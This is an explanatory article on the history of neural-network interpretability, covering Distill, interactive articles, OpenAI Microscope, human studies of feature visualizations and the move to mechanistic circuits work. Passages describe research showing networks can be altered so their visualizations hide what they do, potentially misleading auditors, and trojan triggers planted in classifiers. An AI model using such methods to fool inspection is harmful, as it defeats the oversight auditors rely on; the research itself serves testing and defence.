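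Kendiukhov could also compare directions to search for the same feature in different layers. Only 2–3% of Geneformer's features had a match in the next layer, and no first-layer feature had a match beyond the twelfth layer. Two layers might still represent the same thing in different directions, and Kendiukhov reports other widespread links between features across layers. The random layout may therefore not fully explain why the 2019 atlases didn't align, although a finding about genes may not apply to photographs.

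To test whether the features mattered to the model, Kendiukhov switched off 50 of them one at a time. This typically affected the genes associated with a feature 2.4 times as much as other genes. For a harder test, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment on real cells that had suppressed transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on or off, and checked whether the features responded specifically to the genes that each factor controls. They did so for only 3 of 48 factors. Most of the Geneformer features came from a single line of cultured cells, which might have been too narrow a sample, but adding cells from several tissues raised the number only to 5.

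## What did interactive articles add, and why did Distill stop publishing?

The activation atlas and the displays in "Building Blocks" ran inside the articles that described them, and Distill existed to publish such articles. When it launched on 20 March 2017, Nielsen hoped its articles might one day become a medium for doing exploratory machine learning research as well as reading about it.

### A journal made of web pages

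Distill's founders wanted interactive work to count as science, so they gave the journal peer review, an ISSN and a listing in Google Scholar. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* argues that researchers who built a tool or a visualization often got no credit until they wrote a conventional paper about it. Distill was willing to publish such work directly, and it offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations.

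According to Distill's guide for authors, an editor first decided whether a submission suited the journal. Outside reviewers then judged its communication and design as well as its science, and both stages together could take about four months. After publication, readers could report problems on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a serious problem that the authors ignored might appear in the article's margin. The reviews and source files of every published article were public, and the licence let anyone reuse the text and diagrams. Some articles, including "Building Blocks", also came with notebooks that ran their code. By the guide's estimate, writing and illustrating one article often took more than 100 hours.

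### Research debt

Two days after the launch, Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, explained why they thought those hours were well spent. Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut saves time now and costs more later. Olah and Carter argue that a hasty explanation does the same to a research field, because every later reader has to do the work that the author skipped. For a field of N people who all try to follow each other's work, they estimate each person's effort as

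*a* + *b*N

where *a* is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and *b* the effort of understanding one colleague's. Suppose explaining takes 20 hours and understanding takes 2. In a field of 100 people, each person spends 220 hours. If everyone spent 40 hours on explaining, and this halved the time for understanding, each person would spend 140. In a field of 10 people, the same change would raise the cost from 40 hours to 50.

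The argument therefore depends on how many people read an article. Olah's blog posts had more than 100,000 readers on average, so an extra 100 hours of work would save at least as much time as it took if each reader saved four seconds. With 50 readers, each would have to save two hours. Distill's editors later remarked that thousands of papers are read by only a handful of researchers. The essay's argument is good for explaining a few central ideas very carefully, but weak for doing the same with every paper. The essay also includes no measurement of how much time a good explanation saves.

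Olah and Carter's second claim doesn't depend on the number of readers. They describe good abstractions, notations and visualizations as better "user interfaces for ideas", which help people think as well as learn. Finding them often changes the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery. But people who wanted to do this work had no career path, because few colleagues regarded it as research. Olah had experienced this himself. Most of the articles on his blog had taken him 50 to 200 hours, and he admitted there that he worried his main contribution was knowing how to draw (colah, 2017). He put $25,000 of his own money towards the Distill prize.

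The idea spread beyond the journal. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has a topic page on "distillation", the essay's word for paying off research debt. Raemon quotes the essay at length there in *Distillation & Pedagogy*.

### What a reader can check in a diagram

One Distill diagram covers the early layers of InceptionV1. The text explains, for example, that a circle detector in the layer mixed3a gets its input from curve detectors and a simpler circle detector in the previous layer. A printed figure could show those inputs and their weights, but only the ones the authors chose to include. In the interactive diagram, readers can click on the circle detector and see the 50 neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next layer with the strongest connections to it. If a detector for green patches also had a large weight, readers would see it, even though it didn't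 fit the explanation. They can click on any of those neurons to check its connections in the same way.

This partly answers the complaint that interpretability researchers show only their best examples, but the other problems remain. Although the weights come directly from the network, the icons are still feature visualizations, which may not show everything a neuron responds to. A large weight also matters little if the earlier neuron is rarely active.

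In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website that made neurons available for this kind of inspection outside any particular article. It held pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine well-known image classifiers (the announcement gives both numbers). VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* counts nine, including InceptionV1 and AlexNet, and puts the collection at millions of images. According to InfoQ (2020), the site drew each network as a graph of layers. It showed feature visualizations for the units in a layer, photographs that activated them strongly, and plots of their responses to families of artificial images.

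Each neuron had its own link. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who claims that unit 447 of InceptionV1's layer 4c detects cars, and that it builds on a wheel detector (unit 373 of layer 4b) and a window detector (unit 237 of the same layer). Readers could open all three pages to check the claim. The links also made clear which copy of a network a claim referred to, which was a problem because researchers were using five versions of InceptionV1.

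Researchers could already make most of these pictures with the Lucid library, but examining a neuron took minutes and covering whole networks systematically took hundreds of GPU hours. Microscope cut the wait to seconds. OpenAI said this speed had been essential for finding unexpected features during its Circuits project, such as neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. The site was mainly for interpretability researchers, including those with little computing power. Analytics India Magazine quotes its makers as saying that they hoped neuroscientists would use it too, and that its primary value lay in "persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparisons.

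That value depends on someone keeping the site running. When OpenAI launched Microscope, it planned to add more models within months, but it is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the site. Someone else has built a similar, smaller site that covers only InceptionV1, hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its pages, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, are designed to show an optimized image, the ten ImageNet photographs that most activate a neuron, and the part of each photograph responsible. Its creator presents the optimized image as a hypothesis about the neuron rather than a definitive label.

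### How many readers use the interactive parts?

In 2020, Distill published *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, a review of its own medium by Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and colleagues. They analysed about sixty interactive articles and linked the techniques used in them to research on education and journalism. Hohman told Storybench that such techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention".

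Much of the support comes from studies of single techniques. The review, also a chapter of Conlen's *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021), cites experiments on charts that ask readers to draw the trend they expect before seeing the data. Drawing a guess improved recall, but showing readers other people's guesses had no demonstrated effect on recall. Other experiments found that people learn better from an animation when it is split into short segments. These experiments don't show that a whole interactive article teaches more than a well-written static one, and the review acknowledges that there had been little empirical evaluation of this. Some later papers overstate the evidence. *Demonstrating ViviDoc* (2026) cites the review for the claim that empirical studies "confirm" that interactive articles significantly improve comprehension.

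An interactive diagram can only help readers who use it. The New York Times had said that only a fraction of its readers did, and many designers took this as a reason to avoid interactivity. Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles*, collected better data by recording what readers did in three articles on the open web, over more than 50,000 visits. The figures for desktop computers were:

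| Article | Median time on the page | Use of the main interactive element | Use of further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Basics, on musical rhythm | 86 seconds | 85% played the rhythms | 54% used one of the links in the text |
| The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction | 116 seconds | Median of 4 artworks inspected | About 45% opened the details of an algorithm |
| How To: Tune a Guitar | 78 seconds | Median of 42 tuning adjustments | 14% played an example of beat frequencies, and 2% changed it |

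Most readers therefore used an interactive element when the article was built around it, but far fewer explored optional details. Readers also didn't always think about the elements they used. The guide to dimensionality reduction had a slider that rearranged a map of artworks, but only about 5% of readers went back and forth between moving the slider and looking at the artworks, which they needed to do to understand its effect. On phones, where some features were missing, the median visit was 23% to 52% as long as on a desktop.

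Much of the information in the "Building Blocks" displays appears only when the reader hovers or clicks. If Distill's readers behaved like the readers of these three articles, many of them saw only the starting view. Distill's readers may have been more persistent, since many were researchers, while the three articles reached a general audience through social media. A few determined readers are enough to find a mistake in a diagram and report it on GitHub, but each reader has to use the diagram to learn from it.

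### Learning and enjoyment

Readers may like an interactive explanation without learning more from it, so studies have to measure the two separately. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023) presents an interactive explanation of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. Participants gave it an average rating of 4.18 for how well it explained the role of the text prompt, compared with 3.55 for a static blog post. They also said they enjoyed changing the settings. These responses show what participants thought of the explanation, but not whether they understood how the program works.

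Thomas, Türkay and Parker (2017), in *Explanations and interactives improve subjective experiences in online courseware*, ran randomized trials that varied the activities in an online course, including an interactive that learners stepped through. They measured engagement, mind wandering and interest separately from learning outcomes, and the improvement they report in their title is in subjective experience.

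*Explorable Proofs* (2026) provides more direct evidence of understanding. It tested an interface that let readers run a mathematical proof on examples and see the values at each step. These readers answered questions about the proof more correctly and in more detail than people using a comparison interface that included a chatbot, and an instructor more often preferred their descriptions of the proof. They tried an average of 10.8 examples, while the comparison group asked the chatbot an average of 2.8 questions. But asking a chatbot is also interactive, so the result favours one form of interaction over another and provides little evidence about how interactive articles compare with static ones. The paper also acknowledges that the novelty of the interface may have made people pay more attention.

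Experiments like these show how interaction can help people who have agreed to take part. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), a controlled study of interactive lessons about AI, participants had to work with the interactive version for at least five minutes, while the median reader of the guitar article left after 78 seconds. Even a clear learning gain in such a study would not show how much a journal's readers learn.

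*Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) cites studies in science and engineering education in which learners benefited more from manipulating a model than from static material. It was therefore reasonable for Distill to expect interactive diagrams to help readers who work through them, but nobody has shown how much its own readers gained.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. In their statement, Distill (2021), they explained that they no longer believed in the reasoning behind the journal. They had expected peer review and formal publication to make institutions treat interactive articles as real research. After four years, they thought that open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared and that conservative ones had not changed their minds. They also no longer thought that authors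 were held back mainly by the lack of a place to publish, but by the effort an article takes and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills it requires.

The editors had tried to supply those skills themselves. Although they were volunteers with other jobs, they spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams and the writing. This was awkward because they were helping authors whose work they might then have to reject. Their advice often came too late to change an article's foundations. Sometimes they contributed so much that the authors offered them co-authorship, which would have given them a personal stake in the decision to publish.

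Distill's editors were also among the few people who wanted to write such articles. Critics saw the editors' own papers as a sign that Distill existed to promote them. This criticism applied to much of the interpretability work, because two of the editors, Olah and Carter, wrote it. Distill barred editors from reviewing their own papers and brought in an outside researcher as acting editor, but the suspicion remained, and the editors held back several articles they thought readers would find useful.

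Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals and a standard they could not maintain. By 2021 their reviews had become slow and similar to an ordinary journal's, and they feared that Distill was discouraging others from starting something better. They considered finding successors but wanted to preserve Distill's idiosyncratic character. They advised authors to publish on their own websites with Distill's free template, and allowed existing series such as the Circuits thread to continue.

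The editors' objections in the statement concern the work of running a journal, and would apply equally to a journal of interactive explanations of chemistry. The editors were proud of the articles and thought they had produced a lot of value. They did not claim that interpretability interfaces had failed.

Their diagnosis of the bottleneck fits the experience of the Parametric Press, a magazine that Conlen and Hohman created for interactive articles. It accepted ideas instead of finished articles, and its editors then spent four months helping the authors with design, programming and writing. One author, Omar Shehata, had wanted for years to write an interactive article about the JPEG image format but had lacked the opportunity, support and incentive. A publication can therefore produce new articles by providing the skills that authors lack, but this work also exhausted Distill's editors.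 Conlen still counts academic incentives among the obstacles, since researchers' careers depend on publishing more papers. Those incentives may still have mattered even though Distill failed to change them.

### The cost of an interactive article in 2026

Distill never resumed publication. As of 2026, it takes no submissions, and its home page lists its years of operation as 2016–2021 and describes the hiatus as indefinite. The old articles are still online, but interactive pages tend to break as browsers change. The Parametric Press offered each of its articles as a downloadable archive for this reason.

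Programming tools had begun to reduce the effort of making interactive articles before AI systems could do much of the work. Conlen's Fidyll turned one source file into an interactive article, slides, a video and a PDF. In three test articles, it cut the code that authors had to write by 82–90%, compared with coding the web versions separately in an earlier tool. Conlen also tried using a language model to shorten the text for the slides, but the results were poor.

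Several groups now use language models to generate the whole page. *PaperVoyager* (2026) describes an agent that reads a research paper, identifies which of its mechanisms a reader could manipulate, and writes an interactive web page about them. Its benchmark pairs 19 papers with interactive versions by experts. *ViviDoc* (2026) divides the work among several agents, which first write a structured plan that a person can correct before the agents generate the document. The paper reports that the system clearly outperformed existing ones in experiments and user studies.

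Such tools have probably made a first working version much easier to produce, especially for someone who can't program. But Distill's editors spent their 50 hours on designing diagrams and shaping explanations, and a system can beat other automatic systems without matching that work. Even if a generated page matches an expert's, that doesn't show that readers learn from it. A generated diagram of InceptionV1 could also look convincing while displaying activations that the network never produced, so someone who understands the network would still have to check it.

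## Did the pictures help people predict what a network does?

Neither the 2018 "Building Blocks" article nor the 2019 article on activation atlases reports a controlled study of users. When the atlas researchers pasted a baseball into photographs of whales, they were testing what they themselves had learned from an atlas. In 2020, a group at the University of Tübingen began testing other people, and knew of no earlier study that had done so for neurons inside a network.

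Such an experiment needs a comparison, because people can often guess what a network will do without knowing anything about its insides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people predict correctly 60% of the time without pictures and 67% of the time with them, the pictures improve accuracy by 7 percentage points, even though 67% is 17 points better than tossing a coin.

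### Pictures compared with photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs from ImageNet, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Participants had to pick the strong one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. As a reference, they also saw nine other images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. These reference images were either feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method, or photographs.

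In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. With photographs they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more certain. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number and type of reference images. The uncertainties are two standard errors:

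| Reference images | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment) | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment) | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strong (second experiment) | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

A semantic dictionary shows one icon for each neuron, so the bottom row comes closest to what users of a semantic dictionary see. With a single feature visualization, people scored only about 14 points above guessing. Scores for feature visualizations also differed by ten points between two experiments with the same arrangement, so 82% may be an overestimate.

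Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between people who were familiar with this type of network and people who weren't. Channels that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, which weakens the suspicion that published pictures are unrepresentative. But samples this small could have missed modest differences. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the pictures were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

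The test may favour reference photographs, because participants also chose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues fairly reply that interpretability research mainly aims to explain how networks respond to natural images. But participants could also choose correctly by matching whole scenes. If a channel detects part of an animal's face, for example, grass in both the reference photographs and the correct answer would help them. High accuracy with photographs therefore doesn't prove that people knew what the channel detected.

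### Covering part of a photograph

The 2017 article had claimed that optimization separates what causes a neuron to respond from what only accompanies it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could use this information. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the image. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more strongly. In the example of the animal's face, recognizing the grass would no longer be enough to choose correctly.

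Five groups of 50 crowdworkers each saw a different kind of reference image, or none. The researchers also worked out how well some simple rules would do:

| Basis for the answer | Correct (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine feature visualizations | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |
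| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer region | 63% |

Anyone could follow these rules without knowing anything about the network. People shown feature visualizations scored 7 points higher than people with no help, and about 4 points higher than a rule of thumb would. People did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, and the differences between kinds were not significant. The paper's two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

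The experiment found no sign that feature visualizations help people understand causes better than photographs do. It is weaker evidence on whether the pictures themselves isolate causes. A square that covers a sixth of the photograph can hide an eye, an ear and some fur together, so knowing exactly which of them mattered might not help a participant. The results for partly blurred photographs also suggest that the task limited how well participants could do. These photographs kept only the most important patch sharp, which should have pointed participants to the cause, but they helped no more than the others. However, participants tended to do better when the effects of the two squares differed more.

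### Newer networks and harder questions

A network with more neurons has less need to store several features in one, so its pictures might be easier to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first Tübingen task, with two uncovered photographs, on nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. More than 1,900 people took part.

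With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, though slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers had adjusted the visualization method for each network because earlier researchers had developed it mainly on InceptionV1. They made no feature visualizations for the vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method.

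A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples produced clearly more useful feature visualizations than the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the idea that the fine patterns in optimized images come partly from the same weakness that adversarial examples exploit. Even for this network, photographs were much more helpful than the visualizations.

The standard task uses two photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range. The most discouraging result came from two of the networks, when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile, where about one photograph in 100 activates the unit more strongly. Accuracy with feature visualizations fell nearly to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, which gave no sign that the units behaved differently on the new photographs. Most activations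 in a semantic dictionary of an ordinary photograph will be less extreme than these.

Even the standard scores probably overstate what people understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%, 62 people) and 53.6% on a vision transformer (51.3–55.9%, 46 people). They could still use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer. For example, if those references show corn, the photograph with corn is probably the wrong answer.

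Knowing what a unit ignores is arguably a form of understanding, but a single icon doesn't show what the unit ignores. The correction also reverses the order of two networks. The 2023 study put ResNet-50 ahead of the vision transformer, by 83% to 80%, but measured from each network's own baseline, the transformer led by about 27 points to 23. The advantage of photographs over feature visualizations doesn't depend on this effect, because Borowski and colleagues found it even when they showed no weakly activating images.

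### Can a picture mislead people about the network?

These experiments measured what people could learn from the pictures, while *Don't trust your eyes* examined whether the pictures are reliable. The researchers altered InceptionV1 to make its feature visualizations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without reducing the network's accuracy.

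Both alterations require control over the network, so they matter mostly for audits, where a company could in principle give a regulator a network whose pictures hide what it does. The alterations also show that a network can process optimized images and photographs differently, and the researchers then checked whether ordinary networks do this.

They made pictures of the classes in an unaltered InceptionV1, ran them back through the network, and compared their activations in each layer with those from photographs. On their scale, a score of 1 means that the picture of a cat class resembles photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

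*Don't trust your eyes* concludes that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The test used one recipe and only pictures of whole classes, while most of the Distill pictures show channels inside the network, which have fewer layers before them. A picture that isolates one feature should also differ from a complete photograph. The paper says layers that detect simple features such as edges may respond differently to the two, but layers that detect more complex features should respond similarly to both. Many layers in the middle of the network didn't.

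The paper also argues mathematically that maximizing an activation can't reveal enough about a neuron. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1. Neuron A computes 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second, and neuron B computes 0.1 times the first plus 0.9 times the second. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so an optimizer would produce the same pictures for both. At (1, 0), however, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.1.

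A person who knows only the two extremes can guess the midpoint, here 0.5, and be wrong by at most half the range. The paper proves that no other way of using the extremes guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. Knowing the extremes also doesn't guarantee that someone can tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be more regular. It also assumes that the person sees only one maximum and one minimum, while a set of diverse pictures gives more information. For simple neurons like A and B, the result depends on which inputs the optimizer may use. The two pictures differ if it may use any input of a fixed length, as in the 2009 version of the method. For deeper neurons, the pictures aren't guaranteed to differ, and the collapse of accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that the problem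 also occurs in practice.

The paper still recommends feature visualizations for exploration, always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples, but not for confirming a hypothesis. It adds that people can manipulate dataset examples too.

### What the experiments leave out

A defender of the Distill work can object that the Tübingen experiments tested single units with static images, while the Distill interfaces were meant to combine several kinds of evidence. *Don't trust your eyes* quotes the 2017 article's warning that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". None of the Tübingen participants could see a unit's attribution to a class, follow its connections to other layers, or explore at their own pace.

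This is a good reason not to judge the interfaces by these results. But the experiments give little sign that the missing parts would have made the pictures more useful. Mixing photographs with feature visualizations didn't raise accuracy in the occlusion test, and familiarity with networks didn't help in the first experiment. Diverse pictures can't be enough on their own, because the occlusion test already used nine of them for each channel. If an interface uses icons to label the parts of a network, people who misread an icon will also misread what the interface shows about that part.

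Pictures made with better methods may help people more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO, attributes the old method's limits partly to its reliance on tricks to produce interpretable images. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a version of the occlusion test with 174 participants, several ways of making the pictures and three networks. Both the type of picture and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so results for the 2017 recipe on InceptionV1 may not apply to other methods or networks. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test, in which VITAL did best. To answer the Tübingen results, though, a new method has to help people more than photographs do, as well as more than older pictures do.

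Photographs help little when a network reacts to something the available photographs don't contain. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested this situation with trojans, hidden rules that researchers plant in a network. One rule made the network answer "cicada" when an image contained a fork. Crowdworkers looked at synthetic images designed to reveal the trigger and tried to pick it from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

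With the best of nine methods, people succeeded 49% of the time, about four times the rate of guessing, according to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which describes a follow-up contest. None of the methods worked for triggers that consisted of a visual style instead of an object. Saliency methods struggled even when the researchers gave them images that contained the trigger. This experiment is the best evidence that synthetic pictures can help people find something in a network, although an artificial fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

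### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

The Tübingen researchers also assumed that a single unit is the right thing to show people. Zimmermann and colleagues state this assumption, and superposition is a reason to doubt it. Colin and colleagues instead tested sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed people one MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it responded in them. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

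A click is easier to get right if a feature responds to half the image than if it responds to one small spot. To make the scores comparable, the researchers ranked every pixel by the strength of the response and gave a click at the average strength a score of 0.5. They stretched the ranks above and below that point to fill the scale from 0 to 1. If the average strength lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from there to the top and scores 0.75. The table gives the click scores multiplied by 100:

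| Network | Learned from | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

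The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. They could usually tell roughly where a feature would respond, but the task is too different from the Tübingen one to show that these features are easier to understand than neurons. The four networks trained without class labels, which people now use for many tasks, all scored below the network of the same size trained with labels. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although its features came last on clicks and on agreement, so a display can seem clear to people who misunderstand it.

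Networks whose features responded to small, well-defined regions had higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score). The 2023 study had found no reliable relation of this kind when comparing single units. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's interpretability is unrelated to how well it performs, which is hard to establish with only six networks. One of their interpretability measures had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at dividing images into objects, and a larger sample might have confirmed a real trade-off.

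### Replacing the participants with models

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, and a sparse autoencoder can have many more features. The group released its data so that others could develop automatic measures. A 2024 measure calculates how similar the images look instead of asking people to judge. According to Colin and colleagues, it correlates with the human results.

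Researchers now mostly use language models to explain the features of sparse autoencoders. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure: one model writes an explanation of a feature, and researchers test how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active. OpenAI introduced a version of this with GPT-4 in 2023, and the research group EleutherAI later made the scoring about 150 times cheaper.

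*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test to images. A program divides each image into patches and captions each one. From the captions and activations of five images that strongly activate a feature, a language model generates a possible description of what the feature detects. A model then uses this description to predict the feature's activations in ten other images, five that strongly activate it and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

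The procedure resembles the Tübingen experiments, except that both the explanation and the evidence must be put into words. A feature that people recognize on sight but can't name might therefore score badly. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their measure in a user study, then compared it with the standard measures of interpretability for sparse autoencoders. The standard measures didn't correlate with the new one or with each other, so which autoencoder a researcher judges most interpretable may depend on the measure used.

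*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) returns to the question of causes by giving a model photographs that strongly activate a feature, along with two reconstructions of each, one with the feature turned down and one with it turned up. The model has to infer what the feature represents from what changes between them. If only an ear changes, the pair isolates the ear more directly than a photograph or a 2017 feature visualization could. Researchers could show the same pairs to people and repeat the occlusion test.

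## Why did later mechanistic work turn away from user-facing interfaces?

When the Tübingen group began testing feature visualizations on people in 2020, their developers were already working on a different problem. Olah had started trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, the year *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was published. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented this work in Distill in *Zoom In* (2020) and asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They compared the moment to when biologists first saw cells through microscopes.

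The article makes three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction in activation space, which can be a single neuron or a combination of neurons.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks. The article calls this universality.

Olah and colleagues made the claims deliberately bold, modeling them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's last claim turned out to be badly wrong. The third claim from Olah and colleagues had the weakest support. They had seen a few simple detectors, such as curve detectors, in several image classifiers, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

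The curve detectors in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b show how the object of study changed. Each responds to curved edges at one orientation. A feature visualization shows the curves, but not how the neuron detects them. Olah and colleagues therefore looked at the weights between one of these neurons and a simpler curve detector earlier in the network. The 25 weights form a 5 × 5 grid, in which the positive ones form an arc, so the later neuron detects a longer curve by responding to short pieces of curve at each point along it.

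Suppose the weights are 1 at five positions on the arc and 0 elsewhere. A curve that activates the simpler detector by 1 at all five positions gives a total of 5, while a straight line that does so at only two gives a total of 2. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the total. The group tested this account by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They still couldn't explain many of the smaller weights.

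The 2018 displays showed users a picture of a floppy ear as part of the explanation. *Zoom In* uses pictures to identify the parts of a circuit, and its explanation is in the weights that connect them.

### From images to text

The Circuits thread in Distill ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Some of its researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic and in December 2021 began a successor about language models, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), described its aim as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a model's computations much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

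Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers, which contain neurons, process each vector separately. At the end, the model computes a logit for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, partly because they had made little progress with MLP layers.

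They found that two heads can work together to continue a repeated sequence. Given the tokens A B A B A, the model should predict B. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. At the last A, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to an earlier B because it followed an A, and raises B's logit.

Researchers often draw a map of which tokens a head attends to. Elhage and colleagues used the induction head example to show that these maps can be both informative and misleading. The induction head's map shows that it attends to B, but not that it depends on the record made in the first layer. Someone who looked only at the first head's map would misunderstand that head's role.

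The group still built interfaces, but mainly for researchers studying a model's internals. They wrote that relying on summary statistics is very limiting for something as complicated as a neural network, and that the right interfaces "support both exploration and rigor". They also released a library for interactive visualizations. Explaining a model to other users was no longer the main research problem.

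### A different standard of evidence

The best-documented explanation for this shift is that the researchers' goal changed. *Zoom In* describes two common proposals for judging interpretability research, benchmarks, which many machine learning researchers wanted, and user studies, which researchers from human-computer interaction might prefer. Olah and colleagues instead proposed a standard from natural science, in which researchers make claims about a network that experiments can refute. They thought the field too often asked whether a method was useful "rather than whether we're learning true statements".

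Users matter less under this standard. A claim that certain weights detect curves is true or false regardless of how many people understand the diagram. The claim can be tested rigorously because it is much narrower than an explanation of the whole network.

Olah later gave a related reason. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he has confirmed more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. By 2020, researchers increasingly distrusted those methods.

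The timing fits, since the work on weights began two years before *Zoom In* and well before the move to language models. But the change was gradual. Olah first presented the ideas publicly in 2019 at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization, and *Zoom In* lists feature visualization first among its seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors. It also repeats the older hope that networks could teach people new abstractions, citing an unexpected detector for boundaries between fine and coarse texture.

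The new goal led to a new kind of evidence, the intervention. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if they edit its weights. In language models, researchers often use ablation, which means removing part of a model's computation and measuring the effect.

Elhage and colleagues, for example, tested whether they needed to study chains in which one head copies another's output. They measured a two-layer model's predictions with every head's output set to zero, then restored the contributions of single heads, and finally those of the chains. Restoring the chains made little difference, so they concentrated on single heads. The test didn't cover cases where one head affects where another attends, as in the repeated sequence.

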